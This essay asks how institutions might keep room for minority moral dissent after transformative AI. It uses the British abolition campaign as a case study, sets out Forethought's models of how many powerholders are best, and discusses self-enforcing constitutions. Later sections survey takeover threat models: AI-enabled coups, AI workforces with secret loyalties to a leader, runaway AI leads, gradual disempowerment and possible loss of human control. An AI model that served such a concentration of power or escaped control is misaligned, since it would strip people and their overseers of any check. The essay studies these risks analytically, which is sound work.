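# Designing institutions that keep room for minority moral dissent after advanced AI

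## What moral minorities have relied on and what advanced AI changes

Moral dissent is open disagreement, by a minority, with the moral beliefs or practices that most people or the authorities accept. Organized opposition to slavery in Britain began this way. To survive, organize and persuade, a dissenting minority needs certain enabling conditions, such as a place to go or a private way to communicate. Few people set out to create these conditions. They mostly arose because governments could see very little of what their subjects did, depended on those subjects, and had rivals across the border.

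Transformative AI could remove all three of those limits. The term means AI that can do most human work, including the work of officials, police and soldiers, and so change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The result could be lock-in, where particular values or rulers become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. If the entrenched values included an error as grave as slavery, nobody could correct it. Anyone designing institutions for that period has to know which opportunities past dissenters used, and the campaign against the British slave trade is a useful case because it is unusually well documented.

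### The campaign against the British slave trade

By the 1780s few writers still offered a serious intellectual defense of slavery, yet the slave trade was legal, profitable and almost unopposed in politics. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) gives the Quakers much of the credit for changing this. They were a Protestant sect outside the Church of England, and the law barred them from most public offices. They first had to persuade one another. Their national assembly in London spoke against slavery from the 1720s and told members in 1761 to avoid slave trading, but did not agree to expel members for it until 1774. Quakers in Pennsylvania, the colony William Penn founded partly as a refuge for them, acted earlier and pressed British Quakers to follow.

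In June 1783 the assembly appointed a committee on the slave trade and petitioned the House of Commons. The petitioners described themselves as "engaged in religious duty" (text reproduced in Forgotten Victorians' *Quaker Petition to Parliament for the abolition of the slave trade 1783*). A month later six Quakers began meeting separately. Jones thinks they kept apart from the official committee to reach outsiders, since one of them, William Dillwyn, believed that British Quakers disliked endorsing tracts no Quaker had written. So even within a dissenting sect, the boldest members wanted to organize separately. The two committees placed articles in newspapers from Cork to Newcastle, and by the end of 1784 they had about 150 correspondents around the country, through whom they distributed 11,000 copies of a single tract.

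The Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade, formed in May 1787, inherited this network. Three-quarters of its London committee were Quakers, but its traveling organizer, Thomas Clarkson, and its leader in Parliament, William Wilberforce, were Anglicans. Two formerly enslaved Africans living in Britain, Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, wrote against slavery in their own names. Equiano's autobiography became a bestseller, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807*. In its first year or so, the society printed 76,758 copies of its publications for a little over £1,100, or roughly three and a half pence a copy.

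Anti-slavery organizers did much of their work out of public view. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* follows those in the port of Plymouth, whose committee turned evidence from parliamentary hearings into the famous diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. Organizers who wanted a town meeting normally signed a request asking the mayor to call one. In 1825 John Prideaux, a Plymouth chemist active in the later campaign against slavery itself, advised a neighbor to hold a private meeting first, to draft the resolutions and settle what each person would do in public.

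Over a hundred petitions for abolition reached the Commons in 1788, and 519 did in 1792. The historian Seymour Drescher extrapolated from the records of 44 petitions to estimate that those of 1792 carried as many as 390,000 signatures, which Jones considers a little high. According to National Library of Scotland figures, 185 of the 519 came from Scotland, where the great majority of people had no vote. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that petitions gave people without a vote a way to reach Parliament.

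Parliament moved slowly and only part of the way. In April 1791 the Commons defeated Wilberforce's first motion by 163 votes to 88. According to Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, sixty MPs had West Indian connections in 1792 and roughly thirty were committed abolitionists, and the planters' lobby spent twice as much as the abolitionists in 1792–93. After the petitions of 1792, the Commons voted 230 to 85 that the trade should end, but only once Dundas, the home secretary, had inserted the word "gradually". The House of Lords took evidence for a few days and then postponed the matter.

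By February 1793 Britain was at war with revolutionary France. Opponents attacked abolition as a French idea, new laws restricted meetings and speech, and support dwindled. The London committee's meeting in May 1804 was its first in seven years. Mullen counts more than 583,000 Africans carried on voyages from British ports between 1793 and the end of Britain's slave trade.

The last stage looked quite different from 1792. As Jones reads the committee's minutes, it avoided public meetings and asked chosen supporters to write to their MPs individually, so that the letters would look spontaneous. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, however, describes a second petitioning campaign around 1805. In 1806 Parliament passed a government bill against supplying enslaved people to foreign territories, and few MPs noticed how far it reached. The prime minister introduced full abolition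 in 1807, and it passed the Lords by 100 to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16.

Historians disagree about how much the public contributed to that result. Drescher argues that popular opinion mattered throughout. Jones finds little sign of its influence in the 1806 votes, and Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* gives more credit to supporters inside Parliament than to mass support. Most likely, the petitions forced Parliament to address the trade, but abolishing it took insiders with the government's backing. Signature totals are also a poor measure of courage. The largest of the period, some 750,000 names in 1814, was for a protest against *France's* slave trade. Huzzey observes that even Caribbean slave-owners could support that demand.

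### What the campaign needed

Six enabling conditions stand out from this history.

1. Dissenters need somewhere to go. Pennsylvania gave Quakers a society where they could try out a stricter rule before their British brethren accepted it.
2. They need to confer in private, while their views are half-formed and their allies few.
3. They need tools of their own. The Quakers had money, trading connections and access to presses that the West India lobby did not control.
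4. Someone with authority has to receive their complaint and be capable of acting on it.
5. The public has to get its opinions from more than one place. Provincial newspapers, chapels and learned societies all carried the argument, and no one office could have closed every route.
6. The other five have to survive a frightened government. The abolitionists lacked this one, and the 1790s show what its absence cost.

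These conditions helped the people who spoke for the enslaved far more than the enslaved themselves, who could not petition Parliament and whose most powerful form of protest was revolt, as in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791. They also helped the planters and merchants on the other side, who petitioned both Houses too.

None of the six existed mainly because someone designed it. Private communication was safe largely because watching everyone was expensive. Ministers could restrict public meetings, which are easy to see, but letters were harder to monitor. In December 1791 William Tuke, a York grocer, wrote to his brother in London with news of the abolition campaign and the accounts for their coffee and tea on the same sheet. A government looking for sedition in such letters would have had to pay clerks to read through a great deal of ordinary business. The same expense protected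 small presses and local networks, because the authorities had to find them before shutting them down.

Rulers also needed workers and soldiers, which gave their complaints some weight. Sir William Elford, who chaired Plymouth's first abolition committee, belonged to the South Devon militia and later served with it in putting down the Irish rebellion of 1798. A state that relies on such men to suppress revolts has a reason to listen to them and leave them some liberties. This dependence could also work against reform. Mullen cites research arguing that after 1795 ministers prolonged the slave trade partly to strengthen the army.

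Finally, no single power governed everywhere, so Quakers could move to Pennsylvania, and in 1783 they could petition the Commons and the American Congress at the same time. Inside Britain, boroughs, churches and newspapers answered to different people, so an argument shut out of one could appear in another. Divided power had a drawback too, because it let Dundas defend delay on the ground that foreign traders would carry on if Britain stopped its slave trade at once.

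### Why those facts may stop holding

By late 2026, AI had come a long way toward being transformative but was not there yet. Systems worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of the research there. They still failed at many jobs that a competent professional can do, and robots remained well behind software.

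The first of the three facts is probably the most fragile, because AI can already read cheaply. Software that can summarize a contract can also summarize Tuke's letter and everyone else's. The need for workers and soldiers would weaken later, as machines took over their jobs, and strikes and boycotts would then lose much of their leverage. It is harder to say whether one power could come to govern everywhere. That depends on how large a lead the first country or company to build such systems gains, and on whether its rivals catch up.

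People who build the technology share the concern. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He pointed to China as a country with both advanced AI and a working surveillance state. He acknowledged that parts of the warning were awkward to give because he sells AI.

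Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that past orders crumbled for specific reasons. Rulers died, they could not fix their successors' values, and rebels or foreigners overthrew them. AI might let a ruler escape each of these, for instance by handing enforcement to systems that never age and whose goals never change. An order could then last even though every earlier one eventually crumbled.

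Forethought, a research organization, also discusses a stricter definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of society locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterward. The feature can still change after that time. The definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will, since the people living under them are affected in much the same way as if change were impossible.

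### Viatopia

If lock-in is the danger, the obvious remedy is to avoid settling too much too early. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The essay contrasts this with two alternatives. One is to choose an ideal society and build toward it, as utopians do, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. The other is to solve the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, keeping a wide variety of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. Room for moral dissent belongs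 with the last three.

The formal definition is looser than the word suggests. In a footnote to the forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) requires an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of a future worth nothing would just qualify.

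David Mathers, commenting on the forum version, asked why anyone should expect to be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. If we are equally bad at both, the change of target is useless or even harmful. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue" what a good society shared with trillions of AI beings would look like. The essay defends the change of target with two analogies. A teenager with no career in mind can still see the point of an education, and lost travelers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk.

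The analogies help only where people agree on what counts as higher ground, and often they don't. The ministers who restricted meetings in the 1790s could have said they were protecting stability, which is also on MacAskill's list. Wei Dai, another commenter, made a similar point about the clause on better arguments, since people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Mathers's objection therefore seriously weakens the case for viatopia as a complete plan. It has less force against the six conditions above, because the case for private letters or a right to petition doesn't depend on picturing a good society centuries away. That case rests on what these protections did when people had them, though one campaign, chosen with hindsight because its cause was right, is weak evidence that they favor the right side in general.

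Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. For dissenters this is the more serious gap, because a society could have abundance, safety and a lively public debate while a single group held all the force. The debate would then last only as long as that group tolerated it.

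## Deciding how much moral disagreement to protect

A designer who wants dissent to survive without a ruling group's permission first has to decide what dissent is for. A right to speak may be enough if the aim is only to keep unpopular ideas in circulation, but dissenters probably need some power of their own if the aim is to change what powerful people do.

### Why protect views that are mostly wrong

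The philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen accept that most unusual moral views are mistaken, in a draft paper that Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes. They still want some people to develop such views, because a few may turn out to be advances, as early opposition to slavery did. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones those will be.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) rests the case for free discussion on human fallibility. People who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false decide the question for everyone else. Mill accepts that governments must act on uncertain judgments, for example when they levy taxes or go to war, but he argues that we are entitled to act on a belief only because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Banning the critics removes that entitlement. He adds that people who never hear a true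 belief challenged forget the reasons for it, and that rival opinions often each contain part of the truth.

Mill's hardest case is Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the best and most enlightened ruler of his age, but who persecuted Christians out of a sense of duty. The example is still relevant because some people expect a sole ruler with superintelligent advisers to work out what is right and then do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) held that view. The essay argues against it because a ruler might choose advisers who share his outlook, as politicians do now, or might dislike the conclusions of open-ended reflection and ignore them.

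Mill thought persecution usually works. He thought truth's one real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until they do so at a time when persecution has lapsed. Lock-in would remove that advantage, since rediscovery achieves nothing if enforcement never lapses.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument is more about power. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept together. Finding those principles requires what she calls experiments in living, in which people try an arrangement and see whether those under it can accept it. Powerful people tend to write the rules in their own favor and are badly placed to notice that they are doing so. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women at once but proposed to free slaves over decades, although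 he admitted that slavery violated their rights.

Anderson thinks debate alone could not correct such bias. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than northern workers, but slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not go south in any numbers to be enslaved. She also argues that powerful people can ignore criticism that has no consequences for them, so protest has to disrupt ordinary life. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) extends the argument to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after abolition. In all three, freed people contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than they would have had under the abstract principles of many white abolitionists.

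All of this evidence concerns slavery. Planters organized too, so numbers and disruption alone can't show who is right. Escapes are much better evidence, because people escaped from slavery and not into it, and that pattern is hard to fake. Anderson's method also struggles with victims who cannot protest. Forethought's examples are chickens, which people slaughter at a rate of some 200 million a day, and future digital minds, which their makers could design never to complain. Only outsiders can speak for these victims, and those outsiders need the freedom that Mill defended.

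### What disagreement costs

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) reviews work suggesting that people who disagree bring out more evidence, scrutinize each other's claims harder and do better on some logic problems. Diverse groups also have more friction and misunderstanding, and they benefit only where members feel able to speak. But these groups are mostly cooperating on a shared task. A moral minority often thinks the task itself is wrong, so these findings probably understate the risk of conflict.

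Moral trade, in which people make deals because they think the deals will improve the world, could reduce that conflict. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, a majority might build its ideal society in the Milky Way and leave distant galaxies to a minority with more demanding ideals. Such deals work best between groups that care about different things. Two sects that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, for example, have little to offer each other.

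Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Even if he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the damage could outweigh a great deal of good elsewhere. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of what they have.

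A minority that campaigns for someone else's welfare, as the campaigners against the slave trade did, is vulnerable because an unscrupulous opponent can threaten to harm those the minority wants to protect. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides. Some bans on destructive acts seem unavoidable, but a majority can misuse the power to ban by outlawing things that it barely cares about and a minority values highly.

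### A model of how many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from 2026, tries to put a number on the right amount of disagreement. It counts powerholders, meaning people or groups with a real share of control over resources and decisions after transformative AI. The basic model has three kinds:

- **Bodhisattvas** hold the correct values and put most of their resources into them. "Correct" here means the values that the essay's author would endorse on reflection.
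- **Rivals** want the same resources for something incompatible, such as societies full of copies of themselves.
- **Easygoers**, the great majority, want a good life close to home and care little about distant galaxies.

Now suppose that someone auctions off space. Easygoers bid up prices in and around the Milky Way, which leaves the distant galaxies cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with equal resources on average, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

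B/(R + B)

One bodhisattva and three rivals would achieve a quarter. With no bodhisattva at all, the future achieves roughly nothing. So while powerholders are few, each extra one is another chance of getting a bodhisattva. Once there are plenty of both kinds, adding people no longer changes the expected share, which settles at p/(p + q), where p is the rate of bodhisattvas and q the rate of rivals. For N independent powerholders, the expected value works out as

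p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If both rates are 1 in 10,000, the expected share of the possible value is about 0.1% with ten powerholders, 9% with 1,000, and 43% with 10,000, and it can't exceed 50%.

Nobody knows what share of people are bodhisattvas, so Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Because that range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same value, until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. However, a few bodhisattvas achieve little if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

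Having more powerholders also helps fund moral public goods, which everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on a private project at 1 and on the shared good at m. If N people each switch one unit to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains N × m, so switching is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m. A good that people value at a thousandth of their own projects needs a thousand contributors. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, so here too the gains continue up to about a million powerholders. For the same reason, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favors spreading power fairly widely while improving people's ability to coordinate. Coordination is difficult because each contributor would do better still by letting the others pay.

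The third benefit is better reflection. A dictator may hear only from yes-men and flattering AI systems, and Forethought expects that ten to a hundred powerholders who disagree would fix most of this. A larger group would include advocates of rare views, who can use AI labor to develop the best version of a view and argue for it to the other powerholders. These gains stop at around 10,000 powerholders, because by then at least one has probably told AI systems to search every known moral view, and millions of new ones, for insights. But a powerholder can switch off an AI system that plays devil's advocate, and Mill would have accepted such a system only as a second best. He wanted people to hear arguments from those who actually believe them, and recommended a devil's advocate where no real opponents exist.

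Destroyers are people whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe on a cosmic scale or threatening to do so to extort concessions. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, and adding them to the basic model puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000. For example, with the earlier rates and one destroyer per million people, expected value peaks at 48% with roughly 26,500 powerholders and drops to 18% with a million. Forethought gives destroyers less weight than the benefits because it thinks a single actor probably couldn't do so much damage. Its overall range for the best number is about 10^4 to 10^6 powerholders.

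The essay acknowledges that this range is rough because it depends heavily on guessed rates. The model assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, and dropping that assumption would probably strengthen the case for diversity. It also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. For these reasons, the author's best guess is that the true optimum lies above the range. The range is nearly useless as a target for a constitution, but it is more useful as an argument against rule by a handful of people. That argument holds unless good values turn out to be common.

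### When powerholders resemble one another

The range also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from everyone alive. If 1 person in 10,000 holds a view, the chance that at least one of N independent powerholders holds it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N. The table compares this with two cases in which powerholders are more alike. In the first, they come in blocs of ten whose members all think the same. In the second, they all share one background, which is equally likely to be any of ten. The view is held by 1 in 1,000 people from one of those backgrounds and by nobody from the other nine, so its average rate is still 1 in 10,000.

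| Powerholders | Independent | Blocs of ten | One shared background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% |

Adding more people can offset blocs but not a shared background. If everyone in power comes from a background that lacks the view, a million powerholders are no more likely to include it than ten. Forethought thinks similarity matters most when few people hold power, since a small group that seizes control, such as employees of one AI company, would probably be close-knit. It worries less about power that ends up with owners of capital in general. A designer should therefore consider where powerholders come from as well as how many there are.

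### Being free to argue without a share of power

Dissent can be tolerated or empowered. Tolerated dissenters may argue but have no share in decisions. Empowered dissenters control some resources or votes, so they can trade, pay for research and refuse to cooperate. The campaign against the British slave trade needed both kinds. Britain's Quakers were mostly tolerated, since the law kept them out of most public offices, while Wilberforce had a seat in the Commons. Forethought's model counts only powerholders, so its range gives no reason to limit how many people may speak. The risk from destroyers comes from what they control, and people who can only argue control very little.

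Free speech may not be enough on its own. Suppose ten people command nearly all AI labor and let everyone else say what they like. In a population of eight billion, a view that 1 person in 10,000 holds has 800,000 supporters, so it is in no danger of dying out, but the chance that at least one of the ten holds it is only 0.1%. With 10,000 independent powerholders, that chance would be 63%. To match it, the view's supporters would need about a 9.5% chance of converting each of the ten, roughly 950 times the view's frequency in the population.

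Rulers sometimes change their minds, as MPs did about the slave trade between 1791 and 1807. But those MPs belonged to a state that needed its subjects' work and military service, and the ten would belong to one that didn't. If machines do the work, a strike disrupts nothing, so the ten would face much less of the pressure that Anderson thinks moral learning requires.

Forethought doubts that people without power could do much to promote rare views. They might lack the AI labor to develop their ideas, and powerholders might not take them seriously. They might also be afraid to press their case because they depend on powerholders' goodwill. Mill noticed the same fear in Victorian England, where he thought public disapproval silenced anyone without an independent income as effectively as the law could. After transformative AI, nearly everyone could be in that position. Giving ordinary people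 access to capable AI would help them investigate their ideas and make their case, but powerholders could still ignore it.

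## Checking whether a protection depends on power staying distributed

James Madison doubted that writing dissenters' rights into law would achieve much, although he went on to draft the US Bill of Rights. His doubts matter now because such laws are an obvious precaution if most people may soon depend on powerholders who don't depend on them. In October 1788 Madison told Thomas Jefferson that "overbearing majorities in every State" had repeatedly violated written bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers", and that Virginia had violated its own whenever it conflicted with popular feeling. He also worried that asking the public to define freedom of conscience would narrow it. Some New Englanders had objected to the Constitution because its ban on religious tests would let Jews, Muslims and unbelievers hold office.

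Madison put more trust in the limited powers of the federal government and in the jealousy of the states. He was relying on bodies with both the power and a reason to resist.

### Limits that rulers have reason to keep

A constitution is self-enforcing when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. The political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) traces that interest to citizens, who can police a government only if they act together. His *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) starts from a simple society of one sovereign and two citizens, in which the sovereign needs the support of at least one citizen. The sovereign falls if both citizens resist a breach, but survives if only one does, and that citizen is worse off for having resisted. Each will therefore resist only if she expects the other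 to join her. A written constitution helps mainly by shaping these expectations, since it defines in advance, for both citizens, what counts as a breach.

The sovereign does best by wronging one citizen and sharing the proceeds with the other. Moral minorities are very vulnerable to this strategy because the majority may be glad to see them silenced. Madison's Virginia fits this pattern, as does Britain in the 1790s, when fear of France left abolitionists with few defenders.

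Leeson and Suarez (2016) argue in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* that nobody will enforce a constitution unless it is self-enforcing. The charter of 1215 was meant to enforce itself by allowing twenty-five barons to seize the king's castles if he broke its terms. King John had the pope annul it within about ten weeks, and the barons went to war.

Most democratic constitutions fail too. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that those adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. If that rate held, about one in 76 would last a century. They argue that a constitution survives only if everyone who could destroy it, including a president who has just lost an election, has a reason to leave it alone.

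A self-enforcing rule can also protect the wrong people. In the United States before the Civil War, a mechanism that might have protected abolitionists instead protected slaveholders from them. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. For decades Congress kept slave and free states in balance, which gave the South a veto. According to Weingast's *American Civil War Project*, attacking slavery in national politics then had a downside and could not succeed, so most northerners avoided it.

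The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a related account of why rulers concede democracy. When the poor can credibly threaten revolution, the rich would like to buy them off with promises, but the rich could break those promises once the threat passes. Extending the vote is more convincing because it gives the poor a lasting share of power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post from a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, describes this as a bargain between capital and labor. If machines make both labor and revolt ineffective, workers have little left to bargain with. That is a reason to negotiate early, though someone would still have to enforce any concession later.

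### The ruler's calculation

These theories suggest a simple condition. A ruler who would like to silence dissent honors a protection when

C + qL > G

C is the cost of repression, q is the chance that resistance succeeds if the ruler breaks the protection, L is the ruler's loss if resistance succeeds, and G is the ruler's gain from silencing the dissenters. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

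| Case | C | q | L | C + qL | G | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 | 0.2 | 50 | 16 | 10 | Holds |
| Repression gets cheaper | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 11 | 10 | Barely holds |
| Resistance gets weaker | 6 | 0.02 | 50 | 7 | 10 | Fails |
| Both happen | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 2 | 10 | Fails |

With these numbers, cheap surveillance does less damage than the loss of leverage, but other numbers could reverse that. In practice the two changes would probably happen together, since a government that reads everyone's messages can find organizers before they have organized anyone. The third case also describes an unpopular minority today that nobody else will defend. Its q is already low, so its protection can fail even without AI.

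G could also fall. A ruler who doesn't need workers has less to fear from agitators and may not bother to silence them. In the final case, dissent survives if silencing it is worth less than 2. Some rulers may even value open debate for its own sake, which would make G negative. This is the best reason to think that dissent might last under an unchecked ruler, and it probably protects a good deal of harmless eccentricity. It protects dissenters much less once they begin to win over the ruler's allies, because G then rises and they lose the protection when they most need it.

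The condition also assumes a ruler who calculates coolly. A frightened government may greatly overestimate G, and an overconfident one may underestimate q.

### Three questions for every proposal

Rulers seldom carry out their own orders, and the people who do have calculations of their own. The enforcement test therefore asks three questions about any protection:

1. Who must act for it to work?
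2. What would that cost them?
3. What happens to them if they refuse?

Suppose the police jail a preacher for condemning the government, and the law entitles her to a hearing. A judge has to order her release, and a prison governor has to carry out the order. If the governor won't, police officers have to arrest him. The judge may lose a promotion for ordering her release, and the governor may lose his job for obeying. A governor who ignores the order risks prison where courts are strong, but may help his career where the ruler controls appointments. The preacher stays in jail if any one of these people has more to lose by acting than by refusing.

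Sometimes the necessary act is a refusal, as when soldiers won't fire on a crowd. The test is then what the soldiers would lose by disobeying. Automation changes who must act in both situations. If software runs the prison and drones patrol the streets, those who control the software must act, and there may be very few of them.

### Four distributions of power

The answers also depend on who else has power. Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

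| Distribution of power | Who could punish a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | Other states or companies with comparable AI | They may not care about a rival's dissenters |
| One leading state with working internal checks | Its courts, legislature, officers and voters | The checks may depend on people whom AI replaces |
| One unchecked group | Nobody outside the group | The protection lasts only while the group wants it |
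| No effective human control | No human being | Dissenters have nobody to persuade who can change anything |

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several develop it. These categories don't distinguish a dominant state whose judges can overrule its president from one whose judges can't, though dissenters are much safer in the first.

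Having many rival powers doesn't guarantee protection for dissenters either, because each power may be unchecked at home. As the EuroSafeAI post notes, automation shifts power away from ordinary people even in a world with several great powers. A dissenter who can't leave her country may gain little from rival powers elsewhere.

### How power could concentrate

Automated labor is the most general route to concentrated power. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces, which someone had to persuade or pay. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could do as much without anyone else's consent. Income would also shift from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer.

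Governments would then have less reason to look after their citizens. At present, healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies loses that incentive, much as some oil states have. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so working institutions may survive a change in who pays for them, at least for some decades.

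Automated coercion would remove a different obstacle, the need for human cooperation. Soldiers can refuse orders and officials can delay them, so anyone planning a coup has to convince many people that it will succeed. This is why scholars model coups as coordination games, according to the EuroSafeAI post. Loyal AI agents would solve this problem for the plotters, but citizens would still have to coordinate with one another. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. A small force can be enough. 80,000 Hours cites past coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

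The third route is a runaway lead in AI research. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could mean an enormous difference in capability. For example, a company three months ahead would be about 19% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Police and armies might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

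Cotra considers trying to keep several AI companies evenly matched, but a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. This could make it more likely that humans lose control of AI.

### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, both kinds of influence weaken.

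The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A manager or minister who insists on keeping humans involved falls behind competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever plots against anyone. In the four-way scheme, that outcome falls under no effective human control.

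Elections could continue while power concentrates. In a scenario on the 80,000 Hours podcast, voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. This would undermine the coordination that citizens need in Weingast's account, where each must notice a breach and expect others to notice it too. That is difficult when the people responsible for the breach also control the news.

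The argument for gradual disempowerment is plausible but relies more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Its weakest step is probably the claim that anyone who resists gets displaced. This is true of a firm in a competitive market but less clear for a large state, which can forbid its companies to automate certain jobs and accept some loss of wealth. Whether the state could sustain that loss depends on how much competitive pressure it faces from rivals.

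### Why concentration may not go so far

Powerful people have a lot to lose from someone else's takeover, and most would resist it. 80,000 Hours also gives several reasons to doubt that a takeover would happen. An acceleration in AI research might slow down, letting other companies catch up. Competition could keep capable models available to ordinary people. Mature democracies almost never have coups, although that record comes from a time when plotters needed human help.

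Rivalry between states is another obstacle. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal describes a contest between the United States and China in which private AI companies increasingly rival states, and he warns that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. But Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

Armed forces also change slowly. Jake Steckler commanded a US Army company with roughly $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and its nuclear command system used floppy disks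 until 2019.

Steckler's argument is about a takeover by rogue AI, but the same delays would hinder a president who wanted an army that never refuses. They matter less for everyday repression, because a government can watch dissenters with cameras and software that reads messages without first replacing its bombers. Slow diffusion is also temporary, since the cavalry did eventually give up its horses, but it gives people time to strengthen courts and legislatures while soldiers can still refuse.

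### How likely is rule by a handful of people?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges of Forethought estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Torges combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The figure is best read as one informed person's judgment that the danger is substantial.

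That 23% probably understates the problem for dissenters. A world run by 30 people would count as having avoided extreme concentration, yet Forethought's model of moral diversity put the best number of powerholders at 10,000 or more. The assumption that AI obeys its controllers also excludes some ways humans could lose control altogether. But anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century would put the risk lower.

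The breakdown may be more useful than the total. More than half of the risk involves heads of government. Torges gives the most weight to an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and to an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. A designer who fears that companies will become too powerful, and so gives a president command of their AI, would therefore guard against about a third of the risk and might well increase the rest.

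## Writing a right to leave that dissenters can use

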